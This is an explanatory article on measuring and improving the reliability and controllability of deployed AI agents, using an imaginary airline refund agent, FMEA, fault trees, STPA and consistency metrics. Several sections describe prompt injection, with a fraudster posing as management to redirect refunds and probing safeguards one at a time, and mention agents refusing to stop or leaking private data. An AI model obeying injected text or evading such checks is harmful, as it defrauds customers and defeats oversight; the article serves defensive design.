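# Controllability and reliability of deployed AI systems: how failures and security holes are found and reduced

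## What it means for an AI system to be reliable and controllable

An AI system is reliable if it keeps doing its intended job for a stated period under stated conditions. It is controllable if someone outside it can see what it is doing and intervene. People look for both properties before they give a system real work, and both make it easier to trust, but a system can have one without the other. Security affects both, because a security hole lets an outsider cause a failure or take control of the system.

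### The refund agent

An imaginary airline handles customer service with an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools over several steps instead of only producing text. The agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a conversation. The airline gives the model written instructions about tone, fare rules and when customers get refunds. When a customer writes in, other software fetches the booking and the relevant pages of the fare rules and adds them to the model's input. A memory store holds notes from the customer's earlier conversations. The model can call tools that look up bookings, send messages and issue refunds, and the airline's permissions limit which bookings those tools can open and how much money they can move. Human staff handle the cases the agent passes to them.

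*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed AI system as the model together with its data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. Even with a capable model, the system can fail because of a change in a tool's data format, a new batch of documents, a late alarm, an ambiguous instruction or an overly broad permission. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single part has visibly broken. The paper also cites experiments in which Tan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the web requests of agent systems and found that reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model.

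In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline's chatbot had given out wrong information about bereavement fares. The refund agent could do more damage by making the same mistake and then issuing a refund based on it.

### Reliability as a probability

Engineers measure reliability as a probability. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under given conditions. This is written R(t) for an interval from zero to t. *Reliability or survival function*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines the same quantity as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. If F(t) is the probability that the unit has failed by time t, then R(t) = 1 − F(t).

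Time here need not be measured in hours. A companion entry, also titled *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, allows operating cycles or distance as the unit, if the engineer states which. For the refund agent, the natural unit is the task, meaning one customer request from first message to final outcome. R(1,000) is then the probability that the agent handles a thousand requests without a failure. If it fails on one request in a thousand and the failures are independent, R(n) = 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for a hundred requests, 0.37 for a thousand and 0.00005 for ten thousand. At a thousand requests a day, an airline whose agent is 99.9 percent accurate would therefore see at least one failure on nearly two days in three.

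Real failures tend to cluster. One outdated page in the fare rules causes the agent to make a mistake with every customer who asks about that fare, so the airline would have more days without failures than the formula predicts, and some much worse days. R(t) is also limited because it was developed for hardware such as light bulbs, which fail only once. An agent keeps working after a mistake and can make more, so Pan and colleagues count repeated failures too, as a running total N(t).

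Such numbers mean little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Pan and colleagues draw these three as a triangle.

The definition of failure has to cover both wrong outcomes and unacceptable ways of reaching right ones, such as a privacy breach or an unauthorised action. The agent has failed if it opens a stranger's booking while paying the correct refund. Noticing that a document is missing and passing the case to staff counts as a success. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning as a failure, though they partly concede that this standard is hard to apply. The reasoning a model writes out may be a justification after the fact, so checking it gives little assurance that the model's actual reasoning was sound.

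The operating conditions, or "operational envelope", include the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools, the changes the operator expects, and hostile conditions. For the airline, they might be refunds of up to 500 euros, named versions of the model and fare rules, and customers who write in English or Spanish about the airline's own flights. The evidence comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. If the airline swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or loads new fare rules, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

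Records of self-driving cars in California show how much measured reliability depends on these choices. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (moments when a test car left autonomous mode) from public-road testing by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, with 224, while Zoox had 58. Per thousand miles, however, Waymo had the lowest rate of the four, at 0.083, and Zoox the highest, at 0.593. The definition of failure matters as much as the mileage. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count omits cases where a car does something dangerous but nobody takes over.

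### Controllability

The most detailed definition for AI comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC. Controllability there is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be a separate piece of software. An AI system has the property if it meets two conditions:

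- It can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that it moves from one state to another.

For the refund agent, the first condition means that staff can see which booking the agent is working on, what it has read, what refund it proposes and whether the money has been sent. ISO/IEC recommend states that are meaningful to the business, that qualified people can observe through logs or similar means, and that last long enough for someone to test them or act on them. "Refund awaiting approval" can be such a state. If only forty milliseconds pass between proposal and payment, a clerk has no time to act, though another program might.

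The second condition requires the hold button to stop the refund tool itself, not just close the chat window while payments continue. ISO/IEC call the worst version of this failure the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. Causes include lost communication, a shortage of resources and security problems. Much of the rest of the specification deals with how a controller takes over and hands back control.

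Deep learning, the technique behind language models, makes the first condition hard to meet in full. Nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so ISO/IEC accept that unidentified states can always exist. The refund tool's states are far easier to list than the model's, which is a good reason to put the controls in the tool. This fits ISO/IEC's view of a controllable AI system as two systems together, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control.

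Car engineers use "controllability" in a different sense. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the vocabulary of the functional safety standard, defines it as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with outside help. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated driving, gives the same definition. The people involved can be the driver, the passengers or someone near the vehicle, so a pedestrian who jumps clear of a runaway car counts towards its controllability despite having no control over the car. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent would be the chance that a clerk or a customer spots a wrong payment and reverses it before it does damage.

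Controllability also differs from corrigibility, which is alignment researchers' term for an AI's own willingness to accept correction. ISO/IEC state that an AI system does not control itself and that an external agent controls it. Even if an AI agent has always stopped when asked, staff may not be able to stop it if it refuses. Cooperation makes control easier, but it is a model behaviour and can fail like any other. Pan and colleagues accept that training can encourage good conduct, but they do not count the agent as the control. They would specify its work as carefully as a junior employee's and restrict its authority like that of an untrusted software account, with checks that the agent cannot waive.

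### The two properties apart and together

Suppose first that the refund agent is both reliable and controllable. It handles months of requests with almost no wrong refunds. Every proposed refund appears in a log beside the documents that support it, and the hold button stops payments within seconds. Staff seldom need the button, but they test it every week and it works.

If the log is removed and the button is connected only to the chat window, the agent is as accurate as before, so it is still reliable, but it is no longer controllable. This becomes a problem if the airline withdraws a refund rule at noon and the agent keeps applying the old rule all afternoon, as its specification requires. ISO/IEC recognize this situation, noting that a system can be in an unsafe state and still operate as specified. The agent's good record may even hide the defect, because people rarely test a button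 they haven't needed.

The reverse is an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong but cannot pay anything until a clerk approves it. Little money is paid out wrongly, but customers wait and the clerk does much of the work. ISO/IEC give a similar example from banking, in which an AI system wrongly predicts that a borrower will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified but has not entered an unsafe state. Whether the airline's system is reliable depends on where the airline draws its boundary. ISO/IEC's definition of a complete system includes its personnel, so the agent and clerk together may well be reliable even though the agent alone is not. That holds only as long as the clerk reads the proposals before approving them.

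An airline's refund agent that is neither reliable nor controllable issues wrong refunds that the airline discovers on its bank statement, and it keeps issuing them after someone has pressed the stop button.

### From fault to failure

To prevent failures, engineers trace them back to their causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

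Suppose the airline changes its bereavement policy and an employee forgets to delete the old page. The leftover page is a fault, which lies dormant until a customer asks about bereavement fares and the search software fetches the page. The fault is then active, and the text in front of the model contains a false rule, which is an error. The error spreads when the model infers that the customer is entitled to 400 euros and drafts a call to the refund tool. A check outside the model that compares the refund with the current policy could still stop the error before it causes a failure. Without that check, the money goes out and the agent has failed. The accounting system then receives a payment that should not exist, so the agent's failure becomes a fault for that system.

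The fault can be in the specification itself. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, and a written description may miss part of that. If the airline never wrote down that refunds must go back to the original card, an agent that refunds a different card has followed its specification but has arguably still failed. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about it.

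The vulnerability connects security to this chain. Avižienis and colleagues define it as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. An attack is a malicious external fault, and it normally needs an existing vulnerability. The vulnerability is usually introduced without malice, and may be a programmer's mistake or a deliberate choice to leave out protection because it costs money or makes the system awkward to use. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to physical interference that reaches a circuit through missing shielding.

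The refund agent might have two such weaknesses. Its refund tool accepts any booking number the model supplies, because a broad permission saved the airline some work, and the model does not reliably distinguish a customer's text from an instruction. A fraudster could exploit both by sending a message that includes a sentence disguised as an order from the airline's management to refund somebody else's booking to a new card. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The model then plans a refund that nobody at the airline authorised, which is an error just as the false bereavement rule was. The same steps follow in both cases, so a sufficiently strict check in front of the refund tool could stop both. An airline that treats security and reliability as separate subjects would probably either build that check twice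 or fail to build it.

The same hole also weakens controllability, because ISO/IEC requires a controller to be authorised, and the fraudster has gained part of a controller's power without that authority.

### Why an attacker differs from chance

Accidents and attacks follow the same chain, but they happen at different rates. Suppose that one ordinary message in a million contains wording that triggers an unearned refund. At 10,000 messages a day, the airline should expect one such refund about every hundred days, and it could reasonably write the money off. A fraudster, however, searches for wording that works. If each new attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 95 percent after 300 attempts, and 300 messages cost almost nothing to send. After the first success, the fraudster reuses the wording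 from other accounts, so the one-in-a-million rate no longer predicts how often the airline will pay unearned refunds.

How well the repeat works depends on the fault. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if its trigger is reproducible and elusive if it is not. They hold that most faults left in large software are elusive, because their triggers are rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Language models often generate text partly at random, so an attack on the refund agent may succeed on one try and fail on the next. This randomness gives the airline only limited protection, because an attacker who can retry without penalty needs only an occasional success.

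The attacker also chooses which failure to cause. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Many accidental refund errors would be small, such as a tax miscalculated by a few euros, but a fraudster tries to get the largest sum the tool will pay, which raises both the probability and the severity. Fixes also last longer against accidents than against attacks. Once the airline deletes the old bereavement page, that accident can't recur, but a fraudster whose phrase is filtered will look for another.

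A reliability figure from ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Avižienis and colleagues point out that tests used to estimate failure rates need inputs that represent actual use. A sample of ordinary messages will seldom contain the one that an attacker would find after a week of trying. Avižienis and colleagues add that probabilistic models usually deal with nonmalicious faults, though some researchers have tried to model malicious ones. Since Pan and colleagues include hostile conditions in the operational envelope, the airline could make one claim about reliability with ordinary customers and another about reliability under attack. The second would state what the attacker can reach and how many attempts they get, for instance a normal customer account and a thousand messages.

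The two groups overlap somewhat. A customer with a weak case who rewords a request five times until the agent approves it is also searching for a favourable input. If the wording that worked is then posted on a travel forum, ordinary customers will soon use it too.

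## Listing the ways a system can fail before it is deployed

Before an airline lets an AI agent pay refunds, its engineers can list the ways the agent might fail and decide what to do about each one. Three methods come from older branches of engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts from single parts or steps and works out what happens if they go wrong. In a fault tree, the team starts from one unwanted event and traces its causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team studies the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines. Security engineers can extend all three methods to cover failures that an attacker causes deliberately.

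### Failure mode and effects analysis

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a US military standard from 1949. Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes three steps: listing the functions of a part or the steps of a process, listing the ways each can go wrong, and finding the impact and cause of each failure. The team then records how it would notice each failure and respond to it.

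The refund agent's steps are roughly to read the message, fetch the booking and the fare rules, decide, pay and reply. Three rows of its table might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Detection signal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds the wrong amount | Model adds up taxes and fees itself | Customer gets a few euros too much or too little | Payment differs from the fare system's own calculation | Let ordinary software calculate the amount |
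| Search software retrieves an outdated policy | Employee forgot to delete the old bereavement page | Every customer who asks about that fare may get a wrong refund | A daily test question with a known answer comes out wrong | Give each page an expiry date and search only current pages |
| Model obeys an injected instruction | Customer's text reaches the model beside the airline's orders | Refund for a stranger's booking goes to a fraudster's card | Booking does not belong to the customer in the chat | Action gate that permits refunds only on the customer's own booking and to the original card |

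Pan and colleagues recommend guarding against unsafe actions with action gates, which are checks outside the model that allow, block or hold each proposed action. They also recommend least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its current task needs.

Better prevention makes a failure rarer and better detection catches more of them, but Barsalou notes that neither makes the failure less severe. Reducing severity requires a change of design. For example, if the tool can send refunds only to the original card, a fraudster who gets past every other check sends the money back to the passenger who paid it, although that passenger may lose a seat.

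### Four levels at which to look

A team tends to write down the failures it has already heard of. To find others, it can go through the four levels into which Pan and colleagues sort the failures of AI systems:

- Component: the model, the data, the search software or a tool goes wrong. After an update, the booking system sends prices in cents, and the agent reads 45 euros as 4,500.
- Operating loop: each output looks plausible, but the cycle of reading, planning and acting goes wrong. The refund tool times out after paying, so the agent tries again and pays the customer twice.
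- Agent conduct: the agent does something it has no authority to do. To settle a dispute, it opens another passenger's booking and compares the fares.
- Network and governance: the failure lies in how agents work together or in how people manage them. The airline adds a second agent to approve the first one's refunds, but both run on the same model and misread the same fare rule.

Failures in the operating loop are hard to distinguish from failures in agent conduct. Pan and colleagues place a failure in the loop if the agent did not carry out its checks and stopping rules, and in conduct if its actions went beyond what it was authorised to do. One incident can involve several levels. For example, they class the Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice mainly as a component failure, but an airline with nobody in charge of old web pages also has a governance problem.

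Published lists of failures can supply more rows. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen, in three groups: reasoning, input and context, and system and operation. Several would be easy for the airline to overlook. In a long conversation, the customer's first message may drop out of the limited text that the model can read at once, and the model gives no sign that anything is missing. A switch to a cheaper model can lower accuracy without setting off an alarm. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) uses eleven layers, starting with hardware and electric power. Most of the lower layers belong to the airline's suppliers, so four levels probably suit it better, but failures can still spread to the airline's system from those lower layers, as Lin and Zhang's paper explains. For example, a memory error in a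 processor can corrupt a model's stored numbers without crashing anything, and the airline would see only odd answers.

### Risk priority numbers

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, and the team has to decide which to deal with first. Traditionally it rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection, where a high rating means that the failure is hard to detect. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the highest. Suppose the airline reserves a severity of 10 for losses that it could neither absorb nor reverse, and rates its three failures as follows:

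| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| Wrong amount | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Injected instruction | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The injected instruction would do the most damage, yet it comes last, behind a miscalculation of a few euros.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, traces this to multiplying the ratings. The ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but is not known to be twice as bad, so a product of such ratings has no definite meaning. If the airline relabelled its top severity from 10 to 20, the severities would keep their order, but the injected instruction would score 80 and rank above the wrong amount. In an example Wheeler takes from the car industry's own manual, a safety hazard in one vehicle in three, which engineers have a fair chance of catching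 before production, scores 360. An equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch at the design stage gets the same score.

The car industry has partly abandoned the risk priority number. Durivage explains in *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* that the handbook jointly issued by the American and German industry associations in April 2019 replaced it with "action priority". The team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection, and finds a high, medium or low priority. It must act on a high priority, should act on a medium one and may act on a low one. Barsalou compared the two systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. With a cut-off of 100 on the risk priority number, a team would have had to act on 5,141 of them, while the table gave 3,199 a high priority. Of the high-priority combinations,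 249 scored below 100, so a team using the cut-off would have skipped them.

Action priority does not settle the airline's case, because Barsalou's version of the table gives the outdated policy a medium priority and both other failures a low one. Wheeler's alternative puts the injected instruction first. He sorts failures by severity, then breaks ties by occurrence and then by detection. The drawback, as a reader pointed out under his column, is that a failure rated 8, 1 and 1 outranks one rated 7, 9 and 9. Another reader recalled that FMEA textbooks advise giving attention to any failure with a very high severity, whatever its other ratings. For the refund agent, combining that rule with the action priority table would be sensible. The airline could also replace some of the ratings with quantities that can be multiplied, such as its losses in euros and request counts from its logs.

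### Fault trees

An FMEA examines failures one at a time, and Barsalou lists as a weakness that it overlooks failures that require several events together. Fault trees are designed for such combinations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as a deductive method in which the analyst starts with an unwanted "top event" and uses logic to map the combinations of part failures, human errors and outside events that could lead to it. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains the two main connections, which are the OR gate, where any one input is enough to cause the output, and the AND gate, where all the inputs have to occur, as when every backup must fail before the system does.

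Let the top event be that the airline pays a wrong refund on a given request. For that to happen, the agent must propose a wrong refund AND the action gate must miss it. The agent proposes a wrong refund if it miscalculates the amount (probability 0.003), OR applies an outdated policy (0.002), OR obeys an injected instruction (0.000001 in ordinary traffic). If these events are independent, the OR gate gives the probability that at least one occurs:

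1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.005

With a gate that misses 2 percent of wrong proposals, the AND gate multiplies:

0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

At a thousand requests a day, the airline would pay about one wrong refund every ten days with the action gate, and about five a day without it.

The multiplication is valid only if the agent and the gate fail independently. Suppose the gate checks refunds against the same web page that the agent reads. When the page is out of date, the gate approves every refund based on it. The probability of a wrong refund then rises to about 0.002 + 0.003 × 0.02 = 0.00206, or two a day. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of parts without evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

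The tree shows the same problem without any numbers. Analysts look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. At first, each cut set contains two events, such as an outdated page and a gate that misses the error. Once the gate relies on that page, the outdated page alone is enough to cause the top event. IEEE calls a cut set with only one event a single point of failure. The airline should fix that before working out whether the gate misses 2 or 3 percent of errors.

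### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA grew out of a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety depends on how the parts of a system interact as well as on whether each part works. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Name the losses that the people affected would not accept, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
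2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, look for ways in which it could create a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out what circumstances could lead to each unsafe control action, and write requirements to prevent them.

For the airline, one loss is money and one hazard is that payments continue under a withdrawn rule. In the control structure, the agent gives the refund tool the command to pay, and a clerk can give it the command to hold payments. The log provides the clerk's feedback. The analyst then checks each command for four kinds of error:

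| | Agent's command to pay | Clerk's command to hold payments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A customer whose flight the airline cancelled gets nothing | Clerk sees "pending" in the log and does not know the money has gone |
| Wrongly given | Agent refunds a fare that allows no refund | A false alarm leaves hundreds of customers waiting |
| Mistimed | Agent pays before cancelling the ticket, and the customer still flies | The hold comes after the day's payments have left |
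| Stopped too soon or too late | Agent refunds two of four passengers on a booking and stops | Clerk lifts the hold before anyone has deleted the old page |

The method can find problems like the late hold, which can happen even when every part works as intended. If the log updates every half hour and a clerk needs a supervisor's approval to stop payments, the hold can come too late. An FMEA team that checked the log, the button, the clerk and the supervisor one by one might find nothing wrong.

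Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found the same problem when they applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside a company developing frontier models. They used public documents to construct a generic company in which a safety and security team, software engineers and the agent all act as controllers. One unsafe control action was a shutdown command that comes only after the agent has produced something harmful. The safety team may recognise the need to stop the agent but be delayed by the company's decision procedure, or the warning may wait in a queue before it reaches the team. Both delays can happen without any component failing. Using a companion method for studying how ordinary work varies, they also found that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one, a gap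 that an airline would also face if it upgraded its model.

Carlucci and colleagues did not use FMEA or fault trees because both trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. They did not test either method on the same company, so they have not shown that a good FMEA team would have missed the late shutdown. Anyone who thought of the late shutdown could enter it in an FMEA table or a fault tree, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes fault trees with special gates for the order of events. In STPA, the analyst checks the timing of every command, so nobody has to think of the late shutdown beforehand. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports a common view that STPA covers the causes found by the classical methods and more. However, STPA does not give the airline a probability, so the fault tree is still useful. Carlucci and colleagues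 have also not confirmed their candidate findings at any real company.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a smaller system, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and the email reveals the reason. Every tool has worked as intended, and nobody has attacked the system. The analysts found this hazard by asking what the people affected value, which for the user includes privacy, and then how the agent could violate those values.

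This kind of analysis takes time. Rismani and colleagues met with two researchers every month for eight months for one of three case studies, an insulin injection system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and that developers often lack the expertise. Language models can draft parts of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one propose candidate scenarios, though this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models this way. The hazards included unlogged model calls and a safety report emailed with unresolved errors.

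### Adding an adversary

Security engineers list the ways a system can fail through threat modelling. The team asks who might attack the system, what they want, what they can reach and how they would go about it. Many of the failures this identifies are already in the airline's tables. Doshi and colleagues point out that a calendar agent may delete an important event by mistake or because of an attack, and the loss is the same. The two failures have different causes and ratings.

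The occurrence rating of 2 for an injected instruction came from ordinary traffic. If the airline expects fraudsters to look for wording that works, it might raise the rating to 6. The risk priority number would then rise from 40 to 120, and the action priority in Barsalou's table from low to high. The detection rating may also be too optimistic, since a fraudster who learns that staff review refunds above 300 euros will ask for 290.

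An adversary also changes rows that have nothing to do with injected text. The outdated bereavement page is an accident, but someone who notices that it leads to payouts could file claims from dozens of new accounts. For each row, the team should ask whether someone could profit from causing the failure on purpose. Pan and colleagues include a separate row for hostile environments in their AI version of the table. The causes they list include hidden instructions and poisoned documents or memories, and the signals they suggest include gaps in the record of where text came from.

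Fault trees need more care, because their basic events stand for things that happen at random, as *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) notes. Suppose each new wording has a 1 percent chance of getting past the model and a 2 percent chance of getting past the action gate. A fraudster who has to get past both at once has a 0.02 percent chance per message, and needs about 11,500 messages for a 90 percent chance of success. But if the agent's replies reveal which safeguard stopped the message, the fraudster can work on one at a time. As before, about 300 messages give a 95 percent chance of finding wording that the model obeys. If that wording keeps working, about 150 variations of the refund request give a 95 percent chance of getting past the gate. Together, these 450 messages give the same 90 percent chance of success. The airline can make this harder by giving the same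 reply whichever safeguard refused the request, and by blocking accounts after a few refusals. A gate that follows a fixed rule, such as sending refunds only to the original card, is better still, because rewording the message doesn't help the fraudster get past it.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) surveys risk strategies that do not depend on estimating probabilities. Alongside FMEA, it lists game theory, the analysis of what other players might do. For the airline, a rough description of the attacker is likely to be more useful than a precise occurrence rating. The airline could use the attacker from its claim about reliability under attack, who has one customer account and a thousand messages, and check every row against that attacker.

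### Whether anyone can list the failures

One objection is that listing failures in advance is hopeless for a language model, because nobody can list all its possible outputs. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they do not claim to have found every hazard.

The airline only needs to list the harmful things that the model's outputs can cause, which are far fewer than the outputs themselves. Ten thousand different messages might persuade the agent to refund a stranger's booking, but each must lead to a call to the refund tool with a booking number, an amount and a card. A gate that checks those three entries also works against messages that nobody thought of.

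Doshi and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a formal model of an agent's tools and the data passing between them. Their software checked every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without restrictions, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email. With restrictions, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. The guarantee covers the formal model, not a running product, and holds only if private data is labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they consider it hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

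The list of causes will stay incomplete, and engineers expect to add to it after complaints and changes to the system. Some protections do not depend on the list. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* includes designs that fail safely and compartments that keep damage from spreading. A daily limit on total refunds would also limit the damage, whatever had gone wrong.

The reply is weaker when the system's words cause the harm. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares without needing a refund tool. An airline can list "agent states a wrong fare rule" as a single failure and test for it, but the agent can state a wrong rule in countless ways, and a gate on the refund tool will not stop any of them.

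## Measuring how consistently an AI agent works

Once the airline has listed the ways its refund agent might fail, it can run the agent on test requests and count the failures. Developers usually report the result as an average success rate. The average does not show whether failures are spread across all requests or concentrated in a few kinds, or whether a failed run produced a clumsy reply or sent a payment to the wrong card.

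### Why average success misleads

Suppose that eight customers send an agent the same request, and that the eight runs are independent. Three agents that each succeed in 90 percent of runs could give very different results:

| Where the agent succeeds | At least one of eight runs succeeds | All eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the time on every task | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80 percent of the time on the rest | Nearly 100% | 58% |
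| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The 43 percent is 0.9⁸. The 58 percent is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, because half the tasks never fail. The agent in the bottom row is the easiest to manage, because the airline can identify the requests it always gets wrong and send them to clerks.

Researchers call the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed pass^k. For a single task on which the agent succeeds with probability p:

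pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success with repeated tries and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is the better guide for the airline, because its refund agent can't try again once the money has gone.

Both have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The model succeeded in 61 percent of single runs but succeeded eight times in a row only 25 percent of the time. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives an estimate of 2 percent. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o succeeded consistently on some tasks and almost always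 failed on others.

An unbiased estimate of pass^k from a few runs is the share of all possible sets of k different runs that contain no failure. With c successes in n runs, that share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a task succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the estimate for pass^5 is 126/252, or 50 percent. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this second method gives too high a figure on average.

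More runs do not make up for too few tasks. If an evaluator runs M tasks N times each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(v + q/N) / M

where v is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p). Extra runs shrink only q/N. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make a chance difference between two agents look like a real one.

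### Twelve measures in four dimensions

Pass^k covers only whether the agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way in repeated runs. Robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail, and safety means that failures do limited harm. They turned these into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

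| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen-Shannon divergence) between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
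| | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when users word their requests differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
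| | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it does break one |

If the refund agent handles a request correctly in all five runs, its outcome consistency is 1. One failure lowers it to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because the measure is designed to ignore whether the results are correct. The first published formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, and the team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. The new formula slightly overestimates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds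 at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because it sometimes gets four or five identical results by chance.

An agent can score very differently on the two measures of actions. For example, it may use the same mix of actions in every run but read the booking before the fare rules in some runs and after them in others. This changing order makes its logs harder to audit.

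The Brier score penalizes an agent that is 90 percent sure by 0.01 if it succeeds and by 0.81 if it fails. Calibration alone can make an agent look more useful than it is. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every refund and gets nine in ten right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which refunds to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

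The two safety measures combine into a single risk, which is again the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity:

risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task takes the severity of its worst violation. The safety score is 1 minus the risk. An agent that makes a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks and one that makes a grave violation in 1 percent both score 0.99, although most airlines would much prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out, partly because an average would hide rare disasters.

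### How the study worked

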